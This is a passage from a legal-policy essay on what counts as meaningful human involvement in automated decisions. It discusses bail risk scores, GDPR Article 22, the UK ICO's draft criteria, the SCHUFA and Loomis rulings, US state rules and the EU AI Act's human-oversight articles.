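This reply is stronger in some courts than in others. US judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so they mostly risk reversal, discipline or losing an election. Releasing a defendant is also riskier for the judge than detaining one, because needless detentions, unlike mistaken releases, usually go unnoticed. If the judge released the defendant against the software's advice, the printout also shows that the judge was warned. A judge worried about blame may therefore find it safer to agree with the software than to think independently.

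China's guidance could add to this pressure. It gives judges the right to decline AI assistance and makes them accountable for every decision, but it also encourages courts to develop AI that warns when a ruling deviates from the usual standards. Judges might then have to explain to a supervisor why they departed from the pattern, even for a good reason, while following it without thinking would attract no attention.

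Brazil's rules allow software to draft a ruling, so a long and well-argued text no longer shows that the judge worked through the argument. The duty to interpret, check and revise the draft is meant to ensure that the judge does so, but a judge could change two sentences and claim to have revised it. Checking a draft properly also takes skill that judges have traditionally gained by writing their own. According to the Supreme People's Court, speakers at the November meetings in Beijing warned that the new tools place higher demands on judges and raise new problems for training young ones.

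The reply also depends on the judge having to give reasons. Many bail hearings last only a few minutes and end with a standard form. Hayes's original bill would have required a reason each time an official used an AI recommendation, so the reply would have had some force in Virginia.

### The signature on the bail order

Suppose Virginia's rule applied to the hearing of the man accused of stealing a bicycle. The printout recommends cash bail, and the judge clicks "approve" without opening the file. The hearing very probably complies with the rule, because the judge is the officer legally responsible for deciding on pretrial release. It would comply equally if the judge had spent half an hour reading the hospital records and reached the same result.

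The rule still helps the man because he knows who ordered the bail, and his lawyer can ask that judge to reconsider or take the order to a higher court. The lawyer can also object to the use of the score on any ground the law already allows. But if the order contains only the bail amount and a signature, the lawyer has to guess whether the two missed court dates were decisive and whether the judge knew about the hospital stay.

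Under Hayes's original bill, the judge would have had to write down why the recommendation was right for this man. "High risk score" would be a poor reason, but the lawyer could at least point out on appeal that the judge had given no other. If the judge instead wrote that the man had missed court twice without an excuse, the hospital records would show that this was false.

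## The view that a person must be meaningfully involved in each case

This view requires someone with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome to consider each case before the decision takes effect. A judge who signs a bail order without reading it satisfies the rule that a person must take the final decision, but does not meet this requirement. The idea developed in data protection law, mostly through interpretation of the word "solely".

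### How "solely" came to exclude a token review

France's 1978 data protection law contained an early version of the rule. It barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behavior solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts. The rule has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, since May 2018.

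Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing an online loan application is a standard example. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

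If "solely" in Article 22 were read literally, the rule would be easy to avoid. A bank could let software refuse 500 loans a day and pay an employee to click "confirm" on each one. The EU's data protection regulators rejected this reading in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. Rijo reports that the guidelines require meaningful human involvement, so the bank's decisions would still count as solely automated. The Court of Justice later widened Article 22 in another way in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

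A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers police and other criminal justice authorities. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can make exceptions by law if it gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Unlike Article 22, the directive has no exception for contracts or consent, presumably because a suspect can't bargain freely with the police. It also covers only "solely" automated decisions, so a token review raises the same problem.

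The best-known recent penalty under Article 22 concerned decisions that no human had reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber about €825 million after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

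Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber* reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, but even if the fine stands, it will not show how much a reviewer must do.

The EU has not adopted the changes to Article 22 that the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states appeared to have dropped the Commission's restructuring of the article. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a later compromise, which kept the prohibition but clarified that a company could use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead.

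Member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. On November 17, the German news site Netzpolitik's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. The spring compromise concerned when an organization may automate a decision, so it would not have changed the treatment of token reviews.

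### The UK's definition

The UK has written the regulators' interpretation into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition has applied in full since February 5, 2026. Under the statute itself, an employee who merely clicks "confirm" is now not meaningfully involved, and any dispute is about what "meaningful" requires.

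The same Act made it easier to automate decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). Organizations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention.

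Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Organizations therefore have a reason to overstate how much their reviewers do. If a housing officer's quick look at a recommendation counts as meaningful, the applicant loses a right they would have had if nobody had looked, the right to contest the decision. The applicant may still have other remedies, such as those under the public-law duty to make proper inquiries, which is Huq's main subject.

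Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended by the 2025 Act, set out a separate rule for law enforcement.

| | General rule | Law enforcement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated | No meaningful human involvement | The same |
| Decisions covered | Those with a legal or similarly significant effect | Only those with an adverse effect of this kind |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest condition | Explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorizes the decision |
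| Safeguards | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest | The same four, unless an exemption applies |

The word "adverse" makes the law enforcement rule narrower. An automated decision to keep a suspect in custody would count as significant for that suspect, but a decision to release them would not, although it also changes their legal position.

The exemption departs further from the idea that a person must consider the case first. Police can leave out all four safeguards when necessary for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The software's decision can therefore affect someone before any official has considered it, and the person affected may not know there is anything to challenge.

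Section 50D lets a government minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to exclude token reviews explicitly, or to declare that a fairly weak form of review is enough.

### What a reviewer has to do

The most detailed account of the UK test is in draft guidance from March 31, 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. The draft gives five criteria, under which the reviewer should:

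1. assess the decision at a point when this can really affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person can have influence or authority over a decision without having both. An adviser whose notes the manager always reads has influence but cannot change a decision. A manager may have full authority on paper but little influence in practice if the software closes each case within seconds.

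The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If a benefits office carefully examines 50 of every 1,000 refusals, it may learn a lot about its software, but the other 950 are still solely automated because nobody considered them.

The reviewer must also act before the organization applies the decision and while it is still possible to change it. For example, the ICO considers a decision solely automated if a bank sets a credit limit automatically and has a person look at the case only if the customer challenges the result. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in a particular decision. The organization should also record how a person took part.

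In Baum and Laux's terms, a gate who approves cases without looking at them fails this test, and so does a switch who looks only at exceptions. A switch who studied every case before the deadline might pass, but would be doing much the same work as a careful gate.

The ICO seems not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so it is too early to say what will change. The consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November 13 report on online advertising, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026).

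### The employee who was late for work

The ICO's draft gives a workplace example of meaningful human involvement. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. However, the facts given do not clearly satisfy all five of the ICO's own criteria.

| Criterion | The manager's review |
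|---|---|
| Assessment at a useful point | Met, since the review comes before the warning |
| Ability to influence the outcome | Met, since the manager makes the decision |
| Discretion and authority | Probably met, unless company policy makes the warning compulsory |
| Training | Unknown |
| Relevant data and factors | Met for the clock's records, unclear for anything else |

Training could matter even with a simple time clock. If one terminal runs ten minutes fast, a manager who does not know this can happen may review the records carefully and still warn an employee who was on time.

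The criterion about data and factors is harder to interpret. It could cover only the information the system used, in which case the manager would only need to read the clock times. It could also cover facts the system never had, such as a medical appointment that the employee's supervisor had approved. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a manager who only rereads the system's data can catch a miscount but can't find out whether the employee had a good excuse.

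The ICO may have meant the example only to show that an automated flag can lead to a human decision, but employers looking for a model to copy could conclude that a quick look at the flagged data is enough. The example is also an easy case, because a manager can ask the employee about past lateness, whereas a reviewer cannot check a forecast of future behavior in the same way.

### Employers who misjudged their own systems

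The ICO also spoke with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about their use of automated tools in hiring. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions as part of this process". According to Chambers, the employers did not realise this. Another legal summary, A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026), reports that employers often used the tools without effective human oversight.

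The stage at which they used the tools may help explain the mistake. Automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software rejects 390, and a manager interviews the other ten. The manager may see this as a human decision with some help from software. That is true for the ten people interviewed, but the software alone rejected the other 390.

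An organization's name for its system is therefore weak evidence of what its staff do. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's costs and benefits, notes that many organizations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It infers that only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decisions in 2024 because many systems keep some human involvement. The hiring study suggests a less reassuring explanation, that some businesses do not report automated decisions because they do not recognize them as automated.

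Surveys about checking have a similar weakness. The same assessment cites research in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These answers do not show whether the people checking had the authority, training and information that the ICO asks for. The hiring study covers only about 30 employers, and the ICO cautiously says "likely", so the study cannot show how common the problem is across the UK.

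### Why review every case

The case for individual review starts from the fact that each decision affects a particular person. An audit can show that a bail tool works well for most defendants, but it cannot reveal that one of them missed court because he was in the hospital. Only someone who looks at his case before the order takes effect can find that out in time. If the court checks one file in 20, the other 19 defendants do not benefit from that review.

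Review after the fact can also come too late. Uber's drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were inactive. A defendant who cannot pay bail waits in jail for the decision to be corrected and cannot get those days back.

A weaker test would also leave the law with very little effect. If any human presence were enough, organizations could avoid both the EU's prohibition on automated decisions and the UK's safeguards for them by adding a person with no time, knowledge or power.

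The UK's system provides perhaps the best argument for a demanding test. A person whose case a human has meaningfully considered does not get the special rights to receive information, respond, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. Because human involvement in effect replaces these rights, it should benefit the person who loses them. Each person loses the rights individually, so each needs a human to be meaningfully involved in their own case, even if the standard of review is good on average.

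### Cost, vagueness and missing numbers

Reviewing every case takes time, and organizations often buy software to save time. If an employer receives 10,000 applications and a recruiter spends five minutes on each, the review takes more than 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A rushed employer may shorten the reviews until they are no longer meaningful.

The ICO estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organization £111. It thinks 44,000 UK businesses use automated decisions, so the total would be under £5 million even if all of them read it. It attributes most other costs, such as changing internal procedures and keeping records, to the legislation. This is a fair account of what the guidance adds, but it hardly answers the objection, because the employer has to pay for the same 830 hours whether they result from the guidance or from the Act.

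A better reply is available under UK law, where most organizations can automate decisions openly and provide the safeguards instead of involving a person in each one. The burden of individual review then falls mainly on organizations that want the law to treat their decisions as human ones. This reply is less helpful in the EU, where automation is still prohibited by default. It is also less attractive in bail cases, where the alternative to individual review is to jail people based on a software decision and hear their objections afterward.

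Vagueness is a more serious problem. Two honest managers could disagree about what counts as "suitable" training or an "appropriate" point for review, and the ICO describes its five criteria as non-exhaustive. The ICO considered a fuller option that would have described the stages of automation and specified which ones had meaningful human involvement, but rejected it as too difficult to deliver, citing the time and resources required and the burden on smaller organizations.

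However, the ICO had combined that fuller guidance with a wide review of technical and organizational measures, and its reasons mostly concern the review. They do not explain why the ICO could not have described the stages of automation separately. The ICO calls the current approach an interim solution that it can refine in the statutory code, so the code may be more precise.

The five criteria also set no minimum time per case or minimum rate of disagreement with the software. An official who approves 400 recommendations in a four-hour shift has an average of 36 seconds for each, and it is hard to see how anyone could weigh the relevant facts of a complicated case that quickly.

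The ICO says it wants technology-neutral rules that can adapt to new uses, which is a reason to avoid fixed numbers. A minimum review time would also be a poor test, because a simple case may need two minutes and a difficult one an hour, and an official could meet the minimum by leaving the file open on the screen. A quota for disagreement would be worse, because it would push officials to reject sound recommendations. Officials can also often agree with recommendations without rubber-stamping them, as the Dane County trial showed.

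It seems right to leave such numbers out of the definition, but they could still serve as warning signs. If officials spend thirty-six seconds per case, a supervisor should check whether the review works. The ICO's advice on records could help if officials wrote down which facts they had considered and why they agreed, because a supervisor would learn almost nothing from a ticked box marked "human review completed".

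### The judge's four minutes

The ICO's criteria are easy to apply to the man accused of stealing a bicycle, although European data protection law does not govern the American county court where he appears. If the judge clicks "approve" without opening the file, the decision is solely automated because the judge has not assessed anything, even though the judge has the authority to refuse cash bail and acts before the order takes effect. The clerk who added up the points only supplied data, and the officials who wrote the grid only designed part of the system, so their work does not count as meaningful human involvement either.

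Suppose instead the judge spends four minutes on the case. The judge reads the officer's account, sees that most of the points for missing court came from two missed dates, and asks about them. The lawyer hands over the hospital records. The judge then decides whether the pending charge and the rest of the record still justify cash bail, and writes down the reason. This hearing could meet the standard whether the man goes home or to jail, because the criteria concern how the judge reached the decision.

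A careful judge is most likely to fall short on training. A judge could easily take a score of 5 out of 6 to mean an 83% chance of missing court, when the actual rate in Multnomah County was about half that. A judge who makes this mistake may read every page and still give the score far too much weight, and a few more minutes with the file would not correct the mistake.

Under a rule like the UK's, failing the test would not in itself make the bail order unlawful. The man would gain rights to learn how the court had reached the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. But he could use those rights only after the order had taken effect. If he could not pay, he would be in jail by then and might lose the job he had just started.

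## The view that the AI output must not settle the outcome

On this view, meaningful human involvement depends on how much the AI output contributed to the result. A loan officer may read every application, understand the credit score that comes with it and have full authority to ignore it, yet still refuse almost everyone with a low score. Judged by conduct alone, the officer is probably meaningfully involved in each case. But if the score settled the outcome, the software in effect made the decision, however careful the officer was.

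### A credit score as a decision

The leading case began when a German lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked SCHUFA about her data, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

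That answer left OQ unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. But SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 of the GDPR has three conditions, and the Court applied all of them to the score instead of the refusal:

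1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score by automated profiling.
3. The score affected OQ significantly because lenders draw "strongly" on such scores. The German court had found that a score that is too low leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when the score "plays a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. Adding a loan officer at the bank does not change this, because the agency has already made the decision. The law then prohibits the scoring unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

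The ruling does not make every credit score a decision. MediaLaws' commentary *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal of OQ's loan application. That depends mainly on how lenders use the score. The same score could be a decision for customers of a bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off, but only information for customers of a bank that treats it as a minor factor.

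In February 2025, the Court built on that ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's right.

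### A score that may count but not decide

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score but limited how they could use it.

Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were for planning treatment and supervision, and that judges should not use them to decide on prison or sentence length. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when ruling out probation, and sent him to prison.

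Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check the secret formula and the scores described groups and took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely serve the sentence in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the court found that Loomis's judge had done this.

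The court also required any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to include written warnings:

- The maker treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
- The tool compares offenders with a national sample, and no study had checked it against Wisconsin's population.
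- Some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Its developers designed it for decisions that corrections staff make after sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to work out how much less weight to give it. A judge who learns that a tool may overrate the risk of minority offenders still does not know by how much, or whether it has done so for the defendant in court.

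### Whether a judge can know what decided the case

Loomis's judge later stated that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. That may be true, but there was no hearing without the scores to confirm it. A judge who has read "high risk" three times may see an ordinary history on supervision as a bad one and then sincerely cite that history as an independent reason.

In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who writes about risk assessment, raised the further problem that, all else being equal, someone with a high score is much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. Suppose two offenders have the same record and committed the same crime, and the judge imprisons only the one with the high score. Even if the judge gave the score very little weight, it accounts for the whole difference in their sentences.

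Any useful score seems to be determinative in some cases, at least in the sense that the result would have been different without it. There is little point in showing a judge a score that never changes a sentence.

*Loomis* makes more sense if "determinative" means that nothing else would justify the sentence. An appeals court can check this by setting the score aside and considering whether the judge's other reasons justify the sentence. But this tests only the stated reasons, which may differ from what persuaded the judge. Sentencing laws usually leave judges a wide range, so the same crime and record could often support either probation or prison. A judge whom the score persuaded to choose prison could pass the test by citing the crime and the record.

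### Three American formulas

Legislators and regulators in New York City, California and Colorado have tried to define how much software must influence a decision before their rules apply. Organizations that use a tool meeting the definition take on legal duties, but the rules, unlike *Loomis*, do not limit how much weight a score may be given.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers hiring and promotion tools whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers using such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law's wording could cover almost any useful tool, but the city's consumer and worker protection department narrowed it in *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under that rule, the law applies only if the output is the only factor, counts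 for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people or other evidence supported. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

California considered a test of this kind and then dropped it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision. The final version, *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. It defines this as deciding without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Despite the word "substantially", the test depends on the reviewer's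 conduct, so a score can count for 90% of the result and still fall outside the rules if the reviewer meets all three conditions.

Colorado's rule is the broadest of the three. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, and it applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision in fields such as employment, lending and housing. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law firm ZwillGen reads the second condition as requiring an actual effect on the outcome. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.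 The state's attorney general may issue rules with examples and objective indicators of influence.

Colorado also uses a conduct test, but applies it after the decision. A person who gets a bad result can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority and access to the main evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

### One hiring tool under three laws

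Suppose a company is hiring a warehouse manager and uses software trained on past hiring data to score each résumé from 0 to 100. The company also interviews candidates and gives them a practical test. The table shows how each law would probably treat the software, depending on how the company used it.

| How the company uses the score | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts for 25%, the test for 30% and the interview for 45%. A trained recruiter studies everything and can change the result. | Missed | Missed | Covered |
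| It counts for 50%, with the same recruiter. | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| It counts for 25%, but the recruiter does not know how to interpret it. | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| It rejects everyone below 60 before anyone reads a résumé. | Covered | Covered | Covered |

New York's formula depends heavily on what "weighted" means. In the first row, suppose interview scores range from 70 to 75, test scores from 78 to 82, and software scores from 20 to 95. After weighting, the interview can separate two candidates by at most 2.25 points in the final total, the test by 1.2, and the software by almost 19. The software has the smallest weight but nearly always determines who comes first, which the city will miss if it looks only at the percentages on the scoring sheet.

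Colorado's law avoids this problem because it applies according to the AI's effect on the outcome, but the company has to know that effect. The law also covers weak influence, so a score that changes one result in fifty may bring the same duties as one that changes half. That seems acceptable when the duties are to notify and explain, but it would be hard to defend if the law banned the tool.

### People no one sees

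An AI output most clearly settles an outcome in the last row of the table. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on a draft of the city's rule, points out that most hiring tools sort and score applicants before people make the final choice. It warns that a definition covering only tools that entirely or mostly replace human judgment would leave most scored job seekers unprotected.

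The final rule partly addresses this concern. In one of its examples, an employer uses a tool to screen résumés and schedule interviews. The employer needs a bias audit even though the tool makes no final hiring decision. In the example's hypothetical figures, the tool selects 1,222 of 2,571 applicants, and the other 1,349 go no further.

The influence of a score therefore has to be measured at each stage. A résumé score may completely determine who gets an interview yet have no effect on the final choice, and an average across the whole process would hide this.

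Even a law that covers the screening may not give a rejected applicant a human reader. California generally lets people opt out of automated decisions, and businesses already using the technology must comply by January 1, 2027. But an employer does not have to offer an opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. In Colorado, an employer that rejects thousands of people by software might argue that reviewing each request is not commercially reasonable. New York's audit can show that a tool selects fewer women than men, but not that it misread an individual applicant's résumé.

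### Small tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea to decide which systems need strict controls. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, that normally make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things:

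- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating the files.

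The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. A translation tool gives an official the same file in another language, and the official still has to draw their own conclusions about the person. A profile already contains a conclusion, such as that the person is likely to reoffend or suits a job, and it can shape how the official interprets everything they read afterward. A company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by describing its candidate ranking as mere preparation for an interview.

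The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines take this view when they class the reoffending score for detained young suspects as high-risk. Software that only sorted those suspects' files by date could probably qualify for the exemption, because it would not evaluate anyone.

The profiling rule is easier to apply than a test of influence, because an inspector can look at what the software produces without studying how officials react to it. It is also less precise, because it may exempt software that could influence officials more than a high-risk profile does. For example, a document-sorting tool that puts the most damaging page at the top of every file may be exempt, while a profile that officials routinely ignore stays high-risk.

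### Why weight matters

Rules about reviewers' conduct give organizations a reason to make their reviews look better. A bank could train its loan officers, lengthen their checks and have them write notes on every file, while its refusals still followed the score almost exactly. A rule about how much weight the AI output may carry addresses the part of the process that affects the applicant. OQ needed to know why she could not get a loan, and a better-trained loan officer could not have told her, because the lender did not have the reasons.

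This approach also puts duties on the organization that actually controls the result. Credit agencies, software companies and other suppliers often choose the data and the formula, while the official who signs the decision sees only a number. If the law applied only to that official, a supplier could shape millions of decisions without owing the people affected an explanation. The *SCHUFA* ruling prevents this without requiring proof that the loan officer was careless.

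A defender of conduct tests could reply that a person does nothing wrong by giving a good score great weight after careful thought. Doctors often follow a blood test, and few people would say the laboratory made the diagnosis. This reply is persuasive when the doctor knows what the test measures and when it is unreliable. It is less persuasive for a secret score, because the official cannot know whether to follow the score in a particular case. The argument for limiting an output's weight is therefore strongest where the person relying on it is least able to check it.

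### The difficulty of proving influence

As the Dane County trial showed, officials may agree with software that has barely influenced them. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. When they hide the scores from their officers for another 100 similar applicants, the first bank still refuses 90 and the second only 40. The score changed roughly five outcomes at the first bank and 55 at the second. An outsider who saw only the 95 refusals at each bank could not detect this difference.

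A rejected applicant cannot run this experiment as a bank can, because the applicant does not control who sees the score and has no access to other people's files. A rule that makes applicants prove that the score influenced the decision will therefore protect very few people. It would be fairer to presume influence when the official saw the score and the decision matched it, and to let the organization show otherwise. Colorado's attorney general has the power to adopt such presumptions.

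Even a good experiment can show influence only across a group. The first bank would learn that the score had changed about five refusals in 100, without learning which five. That is enough for a regulator deciding whether the tool needs an audit, but it does not help a judge decide whether the score settled one applicant's case, the question *Loomis* requires courts to consider.

### Reasons that repeat the score

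None of the three American formulas would cover the bail hearing of the man accused of stealing a bicycle. New York's law concerns employment, California's regulations treat government bodies as "nonbusinesses", and Colorado's list of covered fields omits criminal justice. *Loomis* concerned sentencing, but a court could apply the same limit to bail.

Suppose the judge orders cash bail and writes that the score was only one consideration, because the man had missed court twice and had another charge pending. The formula already uses both facts, and the two missed dates account for four of his six points toward missing court. The order would read the same whether the judge reached these reasons from the record or took them from the printout, so it doesn't show that they are independent of the score. The formula leaves out his job, his home with his mother and his hospital stay, all of which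 favor release.

A provisional order would be better evidence. The clerk could hold back the printout, as under the stricter reading of the EU's ban, until the judge had written the order. If that order set cash bail, the printout did not settle the outcome. If the judge first set a signature bond, then changed it to cash bail after seeing "high risk" and no new fact, the man's lawyer could show that the score had made the difference.

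Even this would miss some of the tool's influence, because a judge who has used the PSA for years may be able to estimate a score from the record alone. That judge could write "cash bail" before opening the printout because two missed court dates and a pending charge usually mean a high score.

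## The view that an overseer must be able to catch and correct errors

On this view, human involvement is sufficient if someone would spot a bad recommendation and change it. A judge who follows good recommendations and overrides bad ones has done what is needed, even if the score carried great weight in every case. A judge who has learned to read criminal records the way the PSA does will rarely notice when the tool is wrong, and this view treats that as the main defect in the judge's involvement.

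*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight roughly as follows: an organization deliberately assigns one or more people to monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The EU's AI Act turns a similar idea into law for high-risk systems, which include many of the tools that police and courts use.

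### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the five abilities that the provider must make possible. The right-hand column below applies each one to a court that uses a risk score.

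| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in court |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | Know which facts the score leaves out, and notice if nearly every defendant suddenly scores high |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that the words "high risk" can color the rest of the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read a score of 5 out of 6 as a statement about a group of similar people |
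| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Set a signature bond although the printout recommends cash bail |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Suspend the tool while someone investigates a suspected fault |

The Act requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a provider may not need all five for every system. Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because the stop button is a specific design feature, while "understanding" a system's limits could mean almost anything. They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. In the bicycle case, the input leaves out the hospital stay, so a judge could interpret the resulting score perfectly and still miss the problem.

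Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the court, police force or company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These requirements guard against different failures, such as assigning oversight to a clerk who understands the formula but has no power to change a bail order, or to a new judge who has that power but doesn't know how the formula works.

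Neither article will apply to these tools until December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and attributes it to the late preparation of the technical standards that are supposed to show providers how to comply.

The same regulation softened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Article 26's requirement that overseers be trained will therefore matter more once it applies.

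### A prepared switch and an inattentive gate

Baum and Laux use their comparison of a prepared switch and an inattentive gate to argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 seems to require only that a human take part, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and able to substantially reduce its risks by intervening. An overseer who watches a system and leaves its output alone can still be useful, provided that they would have stopped a faulty output.

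This comparison is too favorable to Article 14 of the AI Act, because it sets an overseer who intervenes well against a reviewer who only rubber-stamps decisions. EU regulators already treat a token review as no review under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it is fairer to compare the overseer with a reviewer who reads each file. That reviewer will see cases that the overseer lets through.

Baum and Laux also acknowledge that moving people from doing a task to supervising it can make their work harder. They draw on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The overseer has to stay alert without the engagement of doing the task, and gets less practice at it.

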